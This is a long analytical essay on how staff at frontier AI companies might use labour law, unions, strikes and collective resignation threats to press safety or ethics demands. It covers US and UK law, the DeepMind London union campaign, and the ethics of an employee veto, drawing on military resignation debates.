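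The courts also exclude managers, meaning people who make company policy. In *NLRB v. Yeshiva University* (1980), the Supreme Court put the university's professors in this group because they decided what it taught, how it graded and whom it admitted. A researcher who helps choose which models to train could be excluded for the same reason. But the Court said that professionals who only make decisions within their assigned projects remain employees, even if they lead a team of engineers. Most researchers are therefore probably covered, but the senior people whose departure would hurt a company most are the most likely to be excluded.

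### Strikes and replacements

Only a recognised union can make a company negotiate, and only on certain subjects. In *First National Maintenance v. NLRB* (1981), a cleaning firm had ended its contract with a nursing home and dismissed the workers there without first bargaining with their union. The Supreme Court held that the firm had to bargain over the effects of the decision, such as severance pay, but not over the decision itself. The Court gave product design as an example of a decision normally left to management. Under this rule, a union could probably insist on talks about researchers who lose their jobs to AI, but not about whether to train the AI.

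A company may not fire employees for a protected strike, but the Supreme Court held in *NLRB v. Mackay Radio* (1938) that it may hire permanent replacements. Strikers who have been permanently replaced must wait for a vacancy before they can return. A company may not permanently replace employees who strike over its own violation of labour law, so staff who walked out because their company had illegally fired colleagues for organising would be safer than staff who walked out over a training run.

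A research strike has a more serious legal weakness, because the NLRB has long refused to protect employees who turn down part of their work while drawing full pay. In 1999, it applied this rule to teaching assistants at Yale who had withheld students' grades. Researchers who stopped improving models but carried on with other tasks would probably lose their protection. They would have a better case if they stopped all work and gave up their pay.

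### Threatening to resign

On 8 May 1953, the NLRB decided two cases about groups of workers who had threatened to quit over pay, or seemed to. In one, *Southern Pine Electric Cooperative* (1953), seven workers at an Alabama electricity supplier complained about small or missing pay rises. They told the manager they would be working out two weeks' notice unless he did something by the first of the month. One of them had worried that he was too old to afford to quit. The company tried to pay them off early and refused to let them stay even after they dropped the threat. The NLRB ruled that the threat was protected and ordered the company to make up their lost pay and offer jobs back to the five workers it had not already reinstated.

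In the other case, six office workers at a Los Angeles dock handed in a letter offering their resignations from 15 April 1952, "in lieu of satisfactory cost of living increases". The official who first heard the case thought the letter could be either a threat or a final decision to leave. The NLRB decided the six had resigned, because their letter contained no express condition and they had made no earlier demand. So the company was free to replace them, although at least some had told a union official by 11 April that they were willing to stay.

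Organisers are therefore better off writing "we will resign on 1 March unless" rather than "we resign from 1 March". OpenAI's staff included such a condition in their 2023 threat to resign. In *National Labor Relations Board v. Tex-Togs* (1956), another appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, rejected an employer's argument that two employees had ended their jobs simply by saying they would quit unless their demands were met.

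Signers who carry out the threat lose this protection, because the NLRB does not protect employees who abandon their jobs, even as a group. It is also unsettled whether the protection covers a pledge signed months before any dispute. The pledge would contain an express condition, but the lack of an existing dispute counted against the dock workers.

### Abnormally dangerous work

Section 502, added to the Act in 1947, offers stronger protection in a narrower set of cases. If employees quit work in good faith because of "abnormally dangerous conditions for work at the place of employment", the law does not treat them as strikers, which can protect them even if their union has promised not to strike. *Labor Law*, a note in the *Michigan Law Review*, describes metal buffers who walked out when a blower stopped clearing dust from their room. Their union's contract banned strikes, but the NLRB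 held that the employer had to let them return.

A 1974 Supreme Court ruling also requires employees to have objective evidence of danger, which can be hard to provide when harm develops slowly. Workers at TNS, a Tennessee company that made ammunition from depleted uranium, walked out in 1981. The NLRB eventually ordered the company to reinstate them with back pay, but in 2002 an appeals court refused to enforce the order in *TNS, Inc. v. NLRB*.

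The main obstacle for AI staff relying on Section 502 is its phrase "at the place of employment". A model that could help a stranger build a weapon endangers its engineers no more than anyone else. The section might apply if the company asked them to handle a pathogen that the model had designed. No court is known to have applied it to the risks of an AI model itself, so the question remains open, but the wording makes such a claim unlikely to succeed.

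### A changing labour board

The NLRB lacked a quorum for about a year, until January 2026, and has had a 3–1 Republican majority since August, according to Legal 500's *New NLRB Initiatives Signal Shifting Enforcement Priorities Under GC Carey* (2026). Its general counsel, Crystal Carey, decides which complaints to prosecute, and nobody can appeal her decision not to prosecute one. In *Further Guidance Regarding General Counsel Priorities* (2026), Carey told regional offices to apply existing law while she asks the NLRB to reconsider some of it.

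One of her targets is *Miller Plastic*, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Watch This Space* (2026). In that 2023 decision, the NLRB went back to considering all the circumstances when judging whether one employee's protest counts as concerted. A narrower test would mostly hurt the first person to speak up, before any coworkers join in. In October 2026, the Supreme Court also left in place a ruling that Congress can't limit the president's power to remove NLRB members (National Law Review's *Supreme Court Won’t Hear Challenge to NLRB Member Removal* (2026)).

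The basic right to walk out together looks more secure. The NLRB (2018), which also had a Republican majority at the time, found that two linked construction companies had broken the law by firing seven employees over work stoppages.

### Pledges across companies

A pledge signed by staff at several companies also raises antitrust questions, because the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. In 1914 and 1932, Congress exempted workers' joint action over employment terms, and the exemption can cover workers at rival firms. The Supreme Court held in 1941 that a union keeps this exemption as long as it pursues its members' own interests and does not combine with "non-labor groups".

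*FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990) involved about 100 private lawyers in Washington, D.C., who defended poor people for fees set by the city. They stopped taking new cases until the city paid them more. The Supreme Court treated this as illegal price-fixing, although the lawyers said they were also protecting their clients' rights. As independent contractors, they could not rely on the labour exemption from antitrust law. AI researchers are usually employees, but consultants who signed the same pledge might not be protected.

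The Court also distinguished the lawyers from civil rights campaigners who had boycotted white merchants, because the campaigners sought no special economic advantage for themselves. Researchers who want a pause and no extra pay resemble the campaigners in this respect. But the more clearly they act for the public, the harder it may be to show that their dispute is about employment.

A 1982 Supreme Court ruling gives these staff some help. Dockworkers in Florida had refused to load goods bound for the Soviet Union after it invaded Afghanistan. The Court held that this was a labour dispute despite its political motive, so a federal judge could not simply order them back to work. But the ruling was not about antitrust, and nobody has tested labour's exemption from antitrust law on a refusal to train AI models.

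Companies that agree to delay their models take a bigger legal risk, because they are competitors limiting what they produce and have no labour exemption. A safety motive may not be a defence. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineers' society's defence that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from shoddy work. Astral Codex Ten proposes that staff groups at two companies make the deal instead, but concedes that this might be of borderline legality if it looked like a covert agreement between the chief executives. Executives who want a joint pause would take less legal risk by asking the government to require one.

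### Visas and whistleblowers

A worker on an H-1B visa who resigns or is dismissed generally has 60 days to find a new sponsor or change her immigration status, or less if her authorised stay ends sooner. Under immigration rules, taking part in a strike does not by itself breach her visa, so striking is safer for her than quitting, as long as the company doesn't dismiss her.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, protects some employees who report dangers at companies that train frontier models. It covers staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, and does not exclude supervisors. They may report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. To be protected, they need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic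 risk, or that the company has broken SB 53. Catastrophic risks include those that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

The law does not protect strikes or disclosures to journalists. It also may not cover an engineer who trains models but has no responsibility for safety incidents. She could still rely on California's general whistleblower law if she reported conduct she reasonably believed was illegal.

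### Fifty researchers at two companies

Suppose 30 researchers at company A and 20 at company B promise to stop all work if either company drops its commitment to admit independent evaluators. Ten of the 50 are team leads, and four of those decide who gets promoted. Company A drops the commitment, and all 50 stop work.

The four leads are probably supervisors, so their employers could fire them at once. The other 46 are clearly acting together, but they also have to show that the evaluators affect their own working conditions. Company A's staff have a reasonable argument if the evaluators were also supposed to hear employees' complaints and protect them from retaliation. If the demand is only about the model's danger to the public, they may have no protection. The result could depend on the wording of the pledge.

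Company B's staff are in a weaker position because their employer has kept its promise. The law can protect a strike in support of workers elsewhere, but only if the strike serves employees' common interests. Whether a strike over a competitor's AI safety commitment meets that condition is unsettled.

If the stoppage is protected, the companies cannot legally fire the 46 researchers, but they can hire permanent replacements. The researchers' legal position would also depend on what they do next.

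| Choice | Likely legal position |
|---|---|
| Continue to stop all work | Protected if the dispute is about working conditions |
| Resume other work but refuse to train models | Probably unprotected |
| Threaten to resign on a set date unless company A restores the commitment | Protected if the dispute is about working conditions |
| Resign | Lawful, but they lose their protection and the 60 days begin for H-1B workers |

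The antitrust risk is lower if the researchers organised the pledge themselves. If the two chief executives quietly encouraged it so that neither company would fall behind, the authorities could treat it as an agreement between competitors.

SB 53 might help a safety researcher who reports the broken commitment. It requires large AI companies to publish a safety framework and follow it. If company A's framework included the evaluators and the company ignored that part, she could report a suspected violation, and her report would be protected. If the company first changed the framework and published its reasons, it may have complied with the law. Whether she is protected if she stops work would still depend on section 7.

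Enforcing these rights could take years, and an AI company would have finished the disputed training run long before a ruling. The workers who left the cold machine shop waited more than three years for the Supreme Court's decision. Those at TNS waited 18 years for an order in their favour and then lost it.

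## Can a union carry AI safety demands?

OpenAI's staff got Sam Altman back in 2023 with a letter, but they had not elected anyone to speak for them afterwards. A union can keep negotiating after a dispute ends and call on the same people in the next one. Staff at Google DeepMind's London office want to be the first to unionise at a frontier AI company, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*. Their campaign is mostly about military contracts, but it is the closest test so far of whether a union can influence what an AI company builds.

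### What a union adds

Union members pay dues, which can cover lawyers, organisers and sometimes strike pay. They also elect representatives, who can negotiate with management and put its offers to the members.

In Britain, recognition gives a union further rights, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's guide *Trade Union Recognition* (2026). The employer must give the union information it needs for bargaining, and must consult it on mass redundancies and, if the union asks, on health and safety. The employer may not pay employees to give up terms that the union negotiates for them, which makes it harder to buy off members one at a time.

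However, most British collective agreements are "binding in honour only", as Lewis Silkin puts it, so a union can't sue an employer that breaks one and has to fall back on industrial action. But some terms become part of each employee's contract, and employees can enforce those themselves. If Google agreed that researchers could refuse military work, a researcher might be able to enforce that clause in court. A promise to the union that Google would stop selling to armed forces would be much harder to enforce.

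### The drive in London

The campaign began in February 2025, when Alphabet dropped its promise not to use AI for weapons. It grew after Google agreed to let the US Department of Defense use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose" (Mint, *Why Google DeepMind workers in UK are trying to unionise*). In spring 2026, members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) at DeepMind voted 98% in favour of seeking recognition. Only existing members could vote, so the result is weak evidence of support among other staff.

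In early May, the CWU and another union, Unite, asked Google to recognise them jointly. The staff behind the request wanted Google to stop the US and Israeli militaries using its AI, and to restore its old promise on weapons and surveillance. They also wanted an independent ethics body and a right for each employee to refuse projects on moral grounds.

Google had ten working days to reply. On 19 May, it turned the unions down but offered talks through Acas, the state-backed conciliation service, according to CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). Reuters noted that this gave the two sides 20 working days for talks, which they could extend, and delayed any attempt to force recognition by law.

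The talks failed. On 12 November, the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC), an independent tribunal that can order an employer to recognise a union. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Ask UK Arbitration Body to Trigger Union Ballot* (2026), relaying a WIRED report, quotes the CWU's John Chadfield as saying management had treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". A DeepMind spokesman said the company had acted in good faith and had listened both to staff who wanted a union and to those who didn't. By 1 December, staff expected to vote soon, according to Steinhorn, but there was no public date for a ballot.

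Reports differ on whether the unions would represent 1,000 or 1,200 staff. Bot Mutiny gives 1,000 for people in product-focused roles, while Steinhorn gives 1,200 for the whole London office. Both could be right if about 200 people work in other roles. The office may also have grown since May, when the CWU spoke of "over 1,000 workers". Google should have settled the question by now, at least privately, because an employer has five working days to send the CAC a list of everyone in the proposed group.

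### How a union wins recognition

The unions first have to show that at least 10% of the bargaining unit, the group they want to represent, are already members, which means 100 to 120 people at DeepMind. The CAC must also agree that the unit makes sense for managing the company, and can change it if not. Staff hired after the CAC received the application can't vote, according to Thompsons' *Trade Union Recognition*, so Google can't dilute the unions' support by hiring.

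Since 6 April 2026, a union has needed only a simple majority of the votes to win a ballot. Previously, it also needed the support of at least 40% of the unit. Unions also no longer have to produce a petition or similar evidence of likely majority support before a ballot (*New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025*, a 2026 government notice).

DeepMind's organisers hope more than half the office will vote and most voters will say yes. The union would win if 601 of 1,200 people voted and 301 said yes, which is only a quarter of the office. Under the old rule it would have needed 480 yes votes. Osborne Clarke, a law firm, questions how effective recognition will be where few staff are members, and a company has little reason to fear a strike if most of its employees haven't joined the union.

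In a separate deal, Google agreed in November to let another union, Prospect, hold recruitment meetings in its British offices. ITPro's *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win* (2026) links this to new rules on workplace access that came into force on 30 October. The agreement covers about 7,000 employees but not DeepMind, according to UA.News' *Google to grant union access to 7,000 employees*. Google still does not have to negotiate with Prospect.

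### Pay, hours and holidays

If the unions win at DeepMind, Google will have to negotiate over pay, hours and holidays. Recognition ordered by the CAC covers only these subjects unless the employer agrees to add others, according to the CAC's guide *Statutory Recognition*. The unions' formal request in May covered only the same three subjects, and LBC's *Google agrees to talks with UK DeepMind staff over calls to unionise* reported that business strategy and corporate governance were understood to be out of scope. Google has told staff the same, according to Steinhorn.

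None of the campaign's main demands is about pay, hours or holidays. A voluntary agreement could cover much more than these, including how managers allocate work, which is close to a right to refuse projects. But Google has declined to recognise the unions voluntarily, even for those three subjects.

Recognition could still help indirectly. Union representatives would meet management regularly and would be free to raise military work at those meetings. Google could refuse to discuss it, though, and the unions would then have to decide whether to strike.

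### When is a strike lawful?

A British union can call a strike without being recognised by the employer, but it must ballot its members, and the strike must be part of a trade dispute. Otherwise the employer can go to court to stop it. Under *Part V Industrial action* of the main trade union statute, a trade dispute must relate "wholly or mainly" to listed workplace matters, such as terms of employment, discipline and the allocation of work. Disputes over recognition also qualify.

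A 1977 case is unusually close to DeepMind's. BBC broadcasting staff threatened to block the satellite broadcast of the FA Cup final to South Africa, in protest at apartheid. The Court of Appeal ruled that this was not a trade dispute. But Lord Denning, one of the judges, suggested that it might have become one if the union had first asked for a contract term saying its members did not have to work on broadcasts to South Africa.

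DeepMind's staff are asking for almost exactly that kind of term. But judges can look past the wording to the substance of the dispute. In 1982, Lord Cross warned in the House of Lords that a union can't turn an unrelated dispute into one about employment just by insisting that the employer write its demand into contracts. Parliament also tightened the definition that year, from disputes "connected with" workplace matters to those that relate "wholly or mainly" to them, which is still the test now.

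A political motive doesn't automatically make a strike unlawful. In a 1998 case summarised by Old Square Chambers, a judge stopped a series of strikes partly because he thought they had a "wholly political flavour". The dispute was about hospital staff who might move to a private company. The Court of Appeal upheld the ban, but mainly because the union wanted guarantees for people who would work for another employer in the future. A union that wants to protect people outside the company from an AI model would be even further from the statute's list.

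The table applies these rules to possible demands at DeepMind. The answers in the last column are my best guesses, since no British court has considered a strike over what an AI model might do.

| Demand | Must Google negotiate after a CAC order? | Could staff lawfully strike over it? |
|---|---|---|
| Higher pay | Yes | Yes |
| A contractual right to refuse military projects | Only if Google agrees to | Possibly |
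| An independent ethics body | Only if Google agrees to | Doubtful |
| An end to military contracts | Only if Google agrees to | Probably not |
| A pause in training a model | Only if Google agrees to | Probably not |

The research strikes that DeepMind staff have discussed are legally safer in Britain than in the United States. A British union can ballot its members on "action short of a strike", which includes refusing some duties, although the employer may withhold pay. The action would still have to relate to a lawful trade dispute.

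A right to refuse would also do less than its supporters may hope. If ten London engineers declined to work on a targeting system, Google could give the work to ten others, or to staff in California whom the union doesn't represent. The right would let the ten engineers avoid work they object to, but it would stop the project only if too few capable people were left to do it.

### The union Google already has

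Staff can form a union without company-wide recognition, as they did with the Alphabet Workers Union. It launched in the United States in January 2021 with just over 200 members and is open to contractors as well as Google employees. It grew to more than 1,000 members within a few years, still less than 1% of Alphabet's workforce.

The union's clearest results have been for low-paid contractors. Workers who rate the quality of Google's search results got a raise to at least $14 an hour in 2023 after a campaign. In April that year, contractors for YouTube Music in Texas voted 41–0 for the union. US labour officials decided that Google was their joint employer, but Google refused to bargain, and the workers lost their jobs in February 2024 when the contract ended. The union has also spoken out on military work, but it has no comparable record of changing what Google's researchers build.

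One obstacle is that technology staff seldom join unions. Steinhorn cites official US figures showing that 3.7% of people in computer and mathematical jobs belong to unions, compared with about 10% of other workers. High salaries and stock options probably explain much of the gap.

### What Hollywood's writers won

The best-known union agreement on AI is the contract that followed the 2023 Writers Guild of America strike, in which about 11,500 screenwriters stopped work for 148 days. Under the contract, studios could not treat AI output as source material, because doing so would have let them cut a writer's pay and credit. They also could not require writers to use AI, and had to tell writers if any material they gave them came from AI. The two sides did not settle whether studios could train AI on writers' scripts, so the union reserved the right to object.

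These rules control how employers use AI in the members' own jobs. They don't limit how capable the AI can become, and the writers never claimed they did. But a similar rule could matter more inside an AI company, where the members' job is to build the models. For example, researchers could win a clause that bars any AI system from approving changes to its own training code without a human researcher's review. The clause would protect jobs, which would make it easier to bargain over, and keep a person in charge of a step that many safety researchers worry about.

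The writers' union negotiated with all the major studios at once, so no studio had to fear that accepting the rules would put it behind the others. AI researchers lack this advantage because they have no industry-wide union.

### A deal between rival companies' staff

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, thinks staff could get some of the same benefit without formal recognition. In his November 2026 post, he suggests that two OpenAI employees could put up a sign reading "OpenAI Safety Union" and start acting together, or call it a research council if "union" sounded too hostile. He doesn't expect staff at AI companies to seek official status, because a recognised union can make a company bargain but has less freedom to campaign on wider causes.

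He thinks such a group could be useful even at a company its members trust. Executives' promises to admit outside evaluators are hard to believe when nobody inside can hold them to it. Such a promise becomes more convincing if a few hundred employees are ready to protest if the evaluators aren't let in. Staff could also demand figures on how the company divides its computing power or how much AI is speeding up its research.

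Astral Codex Ten's boldest idea is meant to address the fear of falling behind. In its example, OpenAI's leaders want to use looped transformers, a model design that is harder to monitor, because Anthropic might otherwise do so first. OpenAI's staff ask their counterparts at Anthropic whether they would strike if Anthropic built one. If they say yes, both groups can refuse, and neither company has to worry that the other will get ahead. Astral Codex Ten acknowledges that Meta or DeepSeek could still go ahead, but expresses hope that governments could build on the deal.

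The arrangement depends on a promise that would be hard to keep. Anthropic's staff would have to strike just when their company was about to gain an advantage over OpenAI that would probably raise the value of their shares. They would also need to know what other teams at Anthropic were building, and OpenAI's staff would need some way to check, but confidentiality agreements bind both groups. If OpenAI's managers thought there was only a 50% chance that Anthropic's staff would strike, they would still have a good reason to build the model. If the chief executives were quietly behind the deal, it might break US antitrust law.

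Alexander may also underestimate how vulnerable a small group is. He argues that companies won't fire dozens of nearly irreplaceable researchers, because doing so would hurt the company and make national news. That seems right for dozens, but OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October, whatever its reasons, and its other staff did not walk out. An organisation that starts with two people has to survive until it is large enough for his argument to apply.

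### Would the members put safety first?

A union has to win over people who never signed a letter about AI risk, many of whom may not want a union. In November 2026, British staff at Rockstar Games, which makes *Grand Theft Auto*, voted by 75.3% to 24.7% against recognition. Inquisitr's *Rockstar Games' U.K. staff vote 75.3% against union recognition* (2026) reports a turnout of 93.2%, so only about 23% of eligible staff voted for recognition. Recognition would have given them a right to be consulted about AI and layoffs.

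The vote took place during the launch of Rockstar's biggest game in years, which may have made staff feel unusually loyal. The company had also fired 31 union members the year before, which could have angered some voters and scared others. The vote is still a useful warning for DeepMind's organisers.

Even if a union wins, its members may care more about pay than about military contracts or dangerous models. Astral Codex Ten suggests starting with the automation of AI research, which would appeal to people worried about their jobs as well as those worried about safety. But management could address the first concern without the second. If it guaranteed every researcher five years' pay in return for accepting automation, members who had joined to protect their income would have little reason to keep opposing it. The members who feared the technology itself would then have to persuade them to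 turn down the money.

DeepMind's campaign has avoided this problem so far because its supporters joined over ethics, though their main concern is military use of the models. One of the organisers told Steinhorn that people in the United States seemed more worried about AI's risk to humanity, and thought this might be enough to start a union movement there.

### Is there enough time?

The unions applied to the CAC six months after their request to Google. The CAC still has to accept the application, settle the bargaining unit and hold a ballot. The two sides would then have to agree on how to negotiate before they discussed anything of substance. This could easily take until late 2027, and the negotiations would cover only pay, hours and holidays. DeepMind's organisers told Steinhorn that staff need to unionise now, before companies can claim that AI can replace researchers too.

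Less formal pressure can work much faster. Nine days after Sofia Liguori described Google's lifelong ban on criticism to the BBC, the company said it would stop enforcing the ban against former staff. No recognised union was involved. The concession was small, but organisers can ask for others without waiting for a ballot.

Losing a ballot would also delay another attempt. Once the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC) accepts an application, the same union can't make another for substantially the same staff for three years. The CAC's *CAC Outcome* (2025) records a decision on an earlier application by the CWU and Unite concerning Google UK. If the CAC accepted that application for much the same group, the rule could block the current one. If it accepts the current application early in 2027 and the staff vote no, the unions will have to wait until 2030 to try again.

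## Should employees hold a veto over AI company decisions?

Hardly anyone disputes that an employee may resign if she thinks her company is building something dangerous. People disagree more about whether she and 500 colleagues should be able to decide what the company builds by threatening to resign together. Staff at frontier AI companies have no formal veto, but they have one in practice if losing them would harm the company more than dropping its plan.

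A group could do wrong by threatening something that each member is free to do. Most people accept that blackmail is wrong even when the blackmailer is free to do what he threatens. A man may reveal his neighbour's affair or keep quiet about it, but he may not demand money for his silence.

A resignation threat can be a warning or leverage, depending on what the employee would do if it had no effect. If she will leave should the company train a certain model, telling her manager is a warning, and the company is better off for knowing. If she would rather stay whatever happens, and threatens to leave only to change the company's decision, she is using the threat as leverage. Her right to leave is enough to justify the warning, but to justify the leverage she also needs a reason why staff should get their way. The 2023 letter from OpenAI employees was probably more leverage than warning, since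 few of the signers seem to have wanted to work for Microsoft.

### The case for a veto

Kate Andrias, a law professor at Columbia University, argues in *The tech workers building AI are scared of it, too* that the people who write the code and train the models can see risks before regulators, lawmakers or the public can. She wrote this in May 2026, when DeepMind's union campaign had just become public. She wants workers to have a say in what they build, whom it serves and how people use it. This is less than a veto, and Google's management could already ignore the employees who petitioned it.

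Staff would have less need to step in if a regulator could inspect a dangerous model and stop it. The Roosevelt Institute's *A Call for Proactive, Worker-Powered AI Governance*, which calls for stronger worker power, describes US federal oversight of AI as minimal. California's SB 53 requires large AI companies to follow a safety framework, but the companies write it themselves. This argument supports a temporary veto, because it would lose most of its force if Congress created a regulator that could halt a training run.

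People may also refuse to take part in serious harm. *The Right to Strike and Contestatory Citizenship* derives the right to strike from freedom from forced labour, freedom of association and freedom of expression. None of these depends on being poor, so a well-paid engineer has the right as much as a warehouse worker does. However, the right to stop working doesn't entitle employees to stop the project.

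In *Liberty, Equality, and Private Government*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2015) describes the ordinary American workplace as a government with the chief executive as dictator. In her account, workers must obey superiors they did not elect and cannot remove. Those superiors may read workers' email and can change the rules without notice or appeal, and the most common punishment is exile, meaning getting fired. She calls this private government because the people in charge treat their decisions as none of their subjects' business.

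The usual reply is that employees can quit. The economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz compared an employer who fires a worker to a shopper who stops buying from a grocer. Anderson answers that Mussolini was still a dictator even though Italians could emigrate. Quitting doesn't remove the boss, and it often hurts the worker more than the worst punishment he could impose. Most people who leave also end up under another private government. She adds that when nineteenth-century factory workers threatened to quit, the threat had little effect unless they made it collectively, in a strike.

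AI researchers are not the workers Anderson worries about most. She sets aside a tiny elite, such as star athletes, who can dictate their own contracts. But on her account, high pay doesn't make someone free. A king's favourites may live in luxury and do as they please, yet he can throw them into a dungeon on a whim. They lack republican freedom, which means not being subject to anyone's arbitrary power. A researcher with $2.5 million in unvested shares is in a similar position if the company can fire her without a hearing.

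Anderson's argument supports some check on management, but not necessarily a veto. She accepts that large-scale production needs managers who can give orders, and lists four ways to protect the people under them: exit, the rule of law, guaranteed rights and a voice in decisions. A fair hearing before dismissal would address part of her complaint without giving staff any control over what the company builds. She also thinks a government should answer to the people it governs. A staff veto would make an AI company answer to its employees, but members of the public whom a model might harm would still have no say.

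Alex Gourevitch, a political scientist at Brown University, defends much more forceful action in *The Right to Strike* (2018). He sees the right to strike as a right to resist oppression, and thinks it takes priority over property rights and freedom of contract. In his view, strikers may therefore use mass pickets or occupy a workplace, even when that breaks the law. In a separate essay, he explains that easily replaced workers need such tactics, while skilled workers often don't. For example, nearly 40,000 Verizon technicians won a good contract by striking for seven weeks, because the company struggled to replace them.

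AI researchers are more like the technicians, so they don't need Gourevitch's defence of coercion, and they would have trouble using it. He thinks the worst-off workers have the strongest claim, such as poultry workers who wear nappies because they don't get adequate breaks. A researcher on $1 million a year who objects to a new model is not resisting that kind of oppression. Gourevitch also wants a workers' party to link local strikes together and to be accountable to its members. A few researchers who organise a letter over a weekend are not accountable in that way to the people they claim to speak for.

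### The case against

Researchers can know more about a model than anyone else and still have no authority to decide how much risk other people should bear. They can assess whether a model could help somebody make a weapon, but whether faster medical research justifies a 1% chance of this is not a technical question, and a patient may answer it differently from an engineer in San Francisco. Those engineers also don't represent everyone who builds AI. As Andrias points out, the work passes through contractors, data annotators and content moderators at many firms, and most of these people could not stop a project by leaving.

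Employees who own shares also have money at stake, so they may be tempted to block a safety measure that would lower the share price, or to let a dangerous but profitable launch go ahead. Executives and investors have the same conflict of interest, usually with more money involved, but staff can only act as a check on them if the two groups want different things. In 2023, Altman, the investors and most employees all stood to gain from his return, so the staff's power added to the investors' instead of limiting it.

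If the staff are wrong, it is hard to hold them responsible. A board can dismiss a chief executive for a bad decision, and voters can remove a minister. But suppose 300 researchers force their company to cancel a model that would have been safe, and a less careful competitor takes its customers. Nobody can vote the researchers out, and the company can't easily fire them, because it gave in to avoid losing them.

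An employee veto would let staff stop a reckless training run, which is the case supporters tend to imagine, but it would also let them stop the board from pausing one.

### Officers who resign in protest

Scholars of the US military have debated a similar power for years. In 2014, President Barack Obama wanted to keep US troops out of ground fighting, but General Martin Dempsey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told senators he would recommend sending them into ground attacks alongside Iraqi forces if necessary. Jim Golby's *Beyond the Resignation Debate* (2015) describes how critics of Obama's policy urged Dempsey to resign, and how some thought even a private threat to resign might change the president's mind.

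In *Resign in Protest?*, Peter Feaver (2017) argues that supporters of resignation in protest by military officers exaggerate its benefits and understate its harms. Officers can already give advice through the chain of command. If the president rejects it, Feaver thinks the country is very unlikely to gain from a crisis that officers provoke to advertise their disagreement, because elected leaders have a "right to be wrong". In *On Resignation*, the historian Richard Kohn similarly argues that an officer who resigned in protest would politicise the armed forces and probably fail to change the policy. War on the Rocks, a national security website, describes an extreme version of this view, which rejects even resignation because officers who can threaten to resign have leverage over the government they serve.

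Their opponents mostly want a narrow exception. Don Snider, in *Dissent, Resignation, and the Moral Agency of Senior Military Professionals* (2016), argues that senior officers are always morally free to dissent. *Taking a "Pro" Position on Principled Resignation* adds that any organisation runs a serious risk when its senior people stay silent about grave wrongs. The Strategy Bridge's *Exit as Voice* (2020) argues on practical grounds that if anyone's protest could carry weight, generals' and admirals' would.

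James Dubik, a retired general, would allow an officer to resign quietly over a policy that wastes lives. His example is Harold Johnson, the army's chief of staff, who considered resigning over the Vietnam War. But Dubik criticises an alleged plan for Johnson to hold a press conference straight after telling the president he was resigning. He thinks officers cross a line when they threaten to air their concerns in order to embarrass or coerce the government. So even some defenders of resignation reject using it as a bargaining tool, as employees do when they collectively threaten to resign.

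Golby, an army officer, thinks the exception would disappear in practice because aides would leak the reasons for a quiet resignation, and almost any strategy that a general dislikes could count as wasting lives. He also notes evidence that Johnson never fully explained to the president why he objected. Staff who threaten to leave before arguing their case to management would invite the same criticism.

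Another of Golby's objections applies even more directly to a staff revolt. If the military profession as a whole judged a policy immoral, he argues, it would make no sense for one officer to resign quietly, and by the same logic the entire officer corps would have to disobey. The president can replace one general who resigns, but could not replace most of them if they refused together.

Veterans seem less worried than the scholars. Golby reports that the share of veterans who thought a senior officer should resign in protest over an "unwise" order rose from 27% in 1999 to 59% in 2014.

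Feaver and Kohn do agree that officers must refuse illegal orders. Global Military Justice Reform's *Resignation in protest* (2014) raises the harder case of the military's top lawyers, who pushed back but did not resign when they learned that US officials were torturing people. The journalist Tom Ricks called them the first line of defence against torture. If they had all left, more compliant lawyers might have replaced them. AI safety researchers who quit also risk being replaced by more compliant people.

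### Where the comparison fails

The right to be wrong belongs to leaders whom voters can remove. Nobody elected the head of an AI company, so an employee who defies that person is not defying the public. Feaver's advice to use the chain of command also assumes that it leads to an elected official, but at an AI company it leads to a chief executive and a board. A walkout by engineers also can't turn into a coup, whereas military officers command armed forces, and if they got used to bargaining with the government, the result could be far worse than a bad policy.

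The military debate still contains a warning for staff, who can gain unaccountable power if they overrule a board. Menchaca-Bagnulo's *Officer Resignation and the Space Between Theory and Practice* uses civic republicanism to set strict limits on when officers may resign. That position is compatible with Anderson's idea of republican freedom, which belongs to the same tradition. Anderson objects to power that nobody can hold to account, and officers who overruled an elected president would have that kind of power.

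### Two cases

The 2023 resignation threat at OpenAI defeated a board whose job was to protect a public mission. In April 2026, according to Andrias, more than 600 Google employees demanded that the company refuse lawful military work. Someone who approves of one campaign and condemns the other needs a principle that distinguishes them. The table applies four candidate principles.

| Principle | Restoring Altman, 2023 | Refusing lawful military work |
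|---|---|---|
| Whoever has legal authority should decide | Condemns | Condemns |
| Staff may overrule any boss who doesn't answer to them | Approves | Approves |
| Staff should defer to elected governments but not to boards | Approves | Condemns if the government can't get the work done elsewhere |
| Staff may block serious harm but not choose who runs the company | Condemns | Approves if the harm is serious |

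OpenAI's signers could say that the board had behaved like one of Anderson's dictators, since it dismissed Altman abruptly and never gave them a proper reason. But the directors were supposed to put the mission ahead of the interests of investors and staff, and those same groups overruled them. The signers also tried to change who ran the company, which went beyond blocking a decision. They gained no vote in how OpenAI was run, and any future board would hesitate to dismiss its chief executive.

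The Google employees asked Sundar Pichai to reject all classified work because they saw no other way to keep their technology out of autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Their inside knowledge does little to support this demand, since secrecy would prevent most of them from seeing how the armed forces used the models. Their argument from conscience is stronger, but an engineer can satisfy her conscience by refusing the project herself, as DeepMind's union organisers propose. If she also wants to stop willing colleagues from doing the work, she has to show that the harm is serious enough to override their choice and the government's.

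Refusing to sell to a government differs from overruling it. When Google gave up Project Maven, its staff had decided only what Google would do, and the Pentagon could look for another supplier. If staff at every frontier AI company refused together, they would come much closer to what Feaver and Kohn fear from officers. Even then, lawmakers could respond, as Finland's parliament did when the nurses threatened to leave. Which government the staff should defer to is also unclear, since many of DeepMind's researchers in London presumably can't vote in American or Israeli elections. US law is unfavorable to such demands; Reddy notes in the *Yale Law Journal* that it protects "economic" strikes far more than "political" ones.

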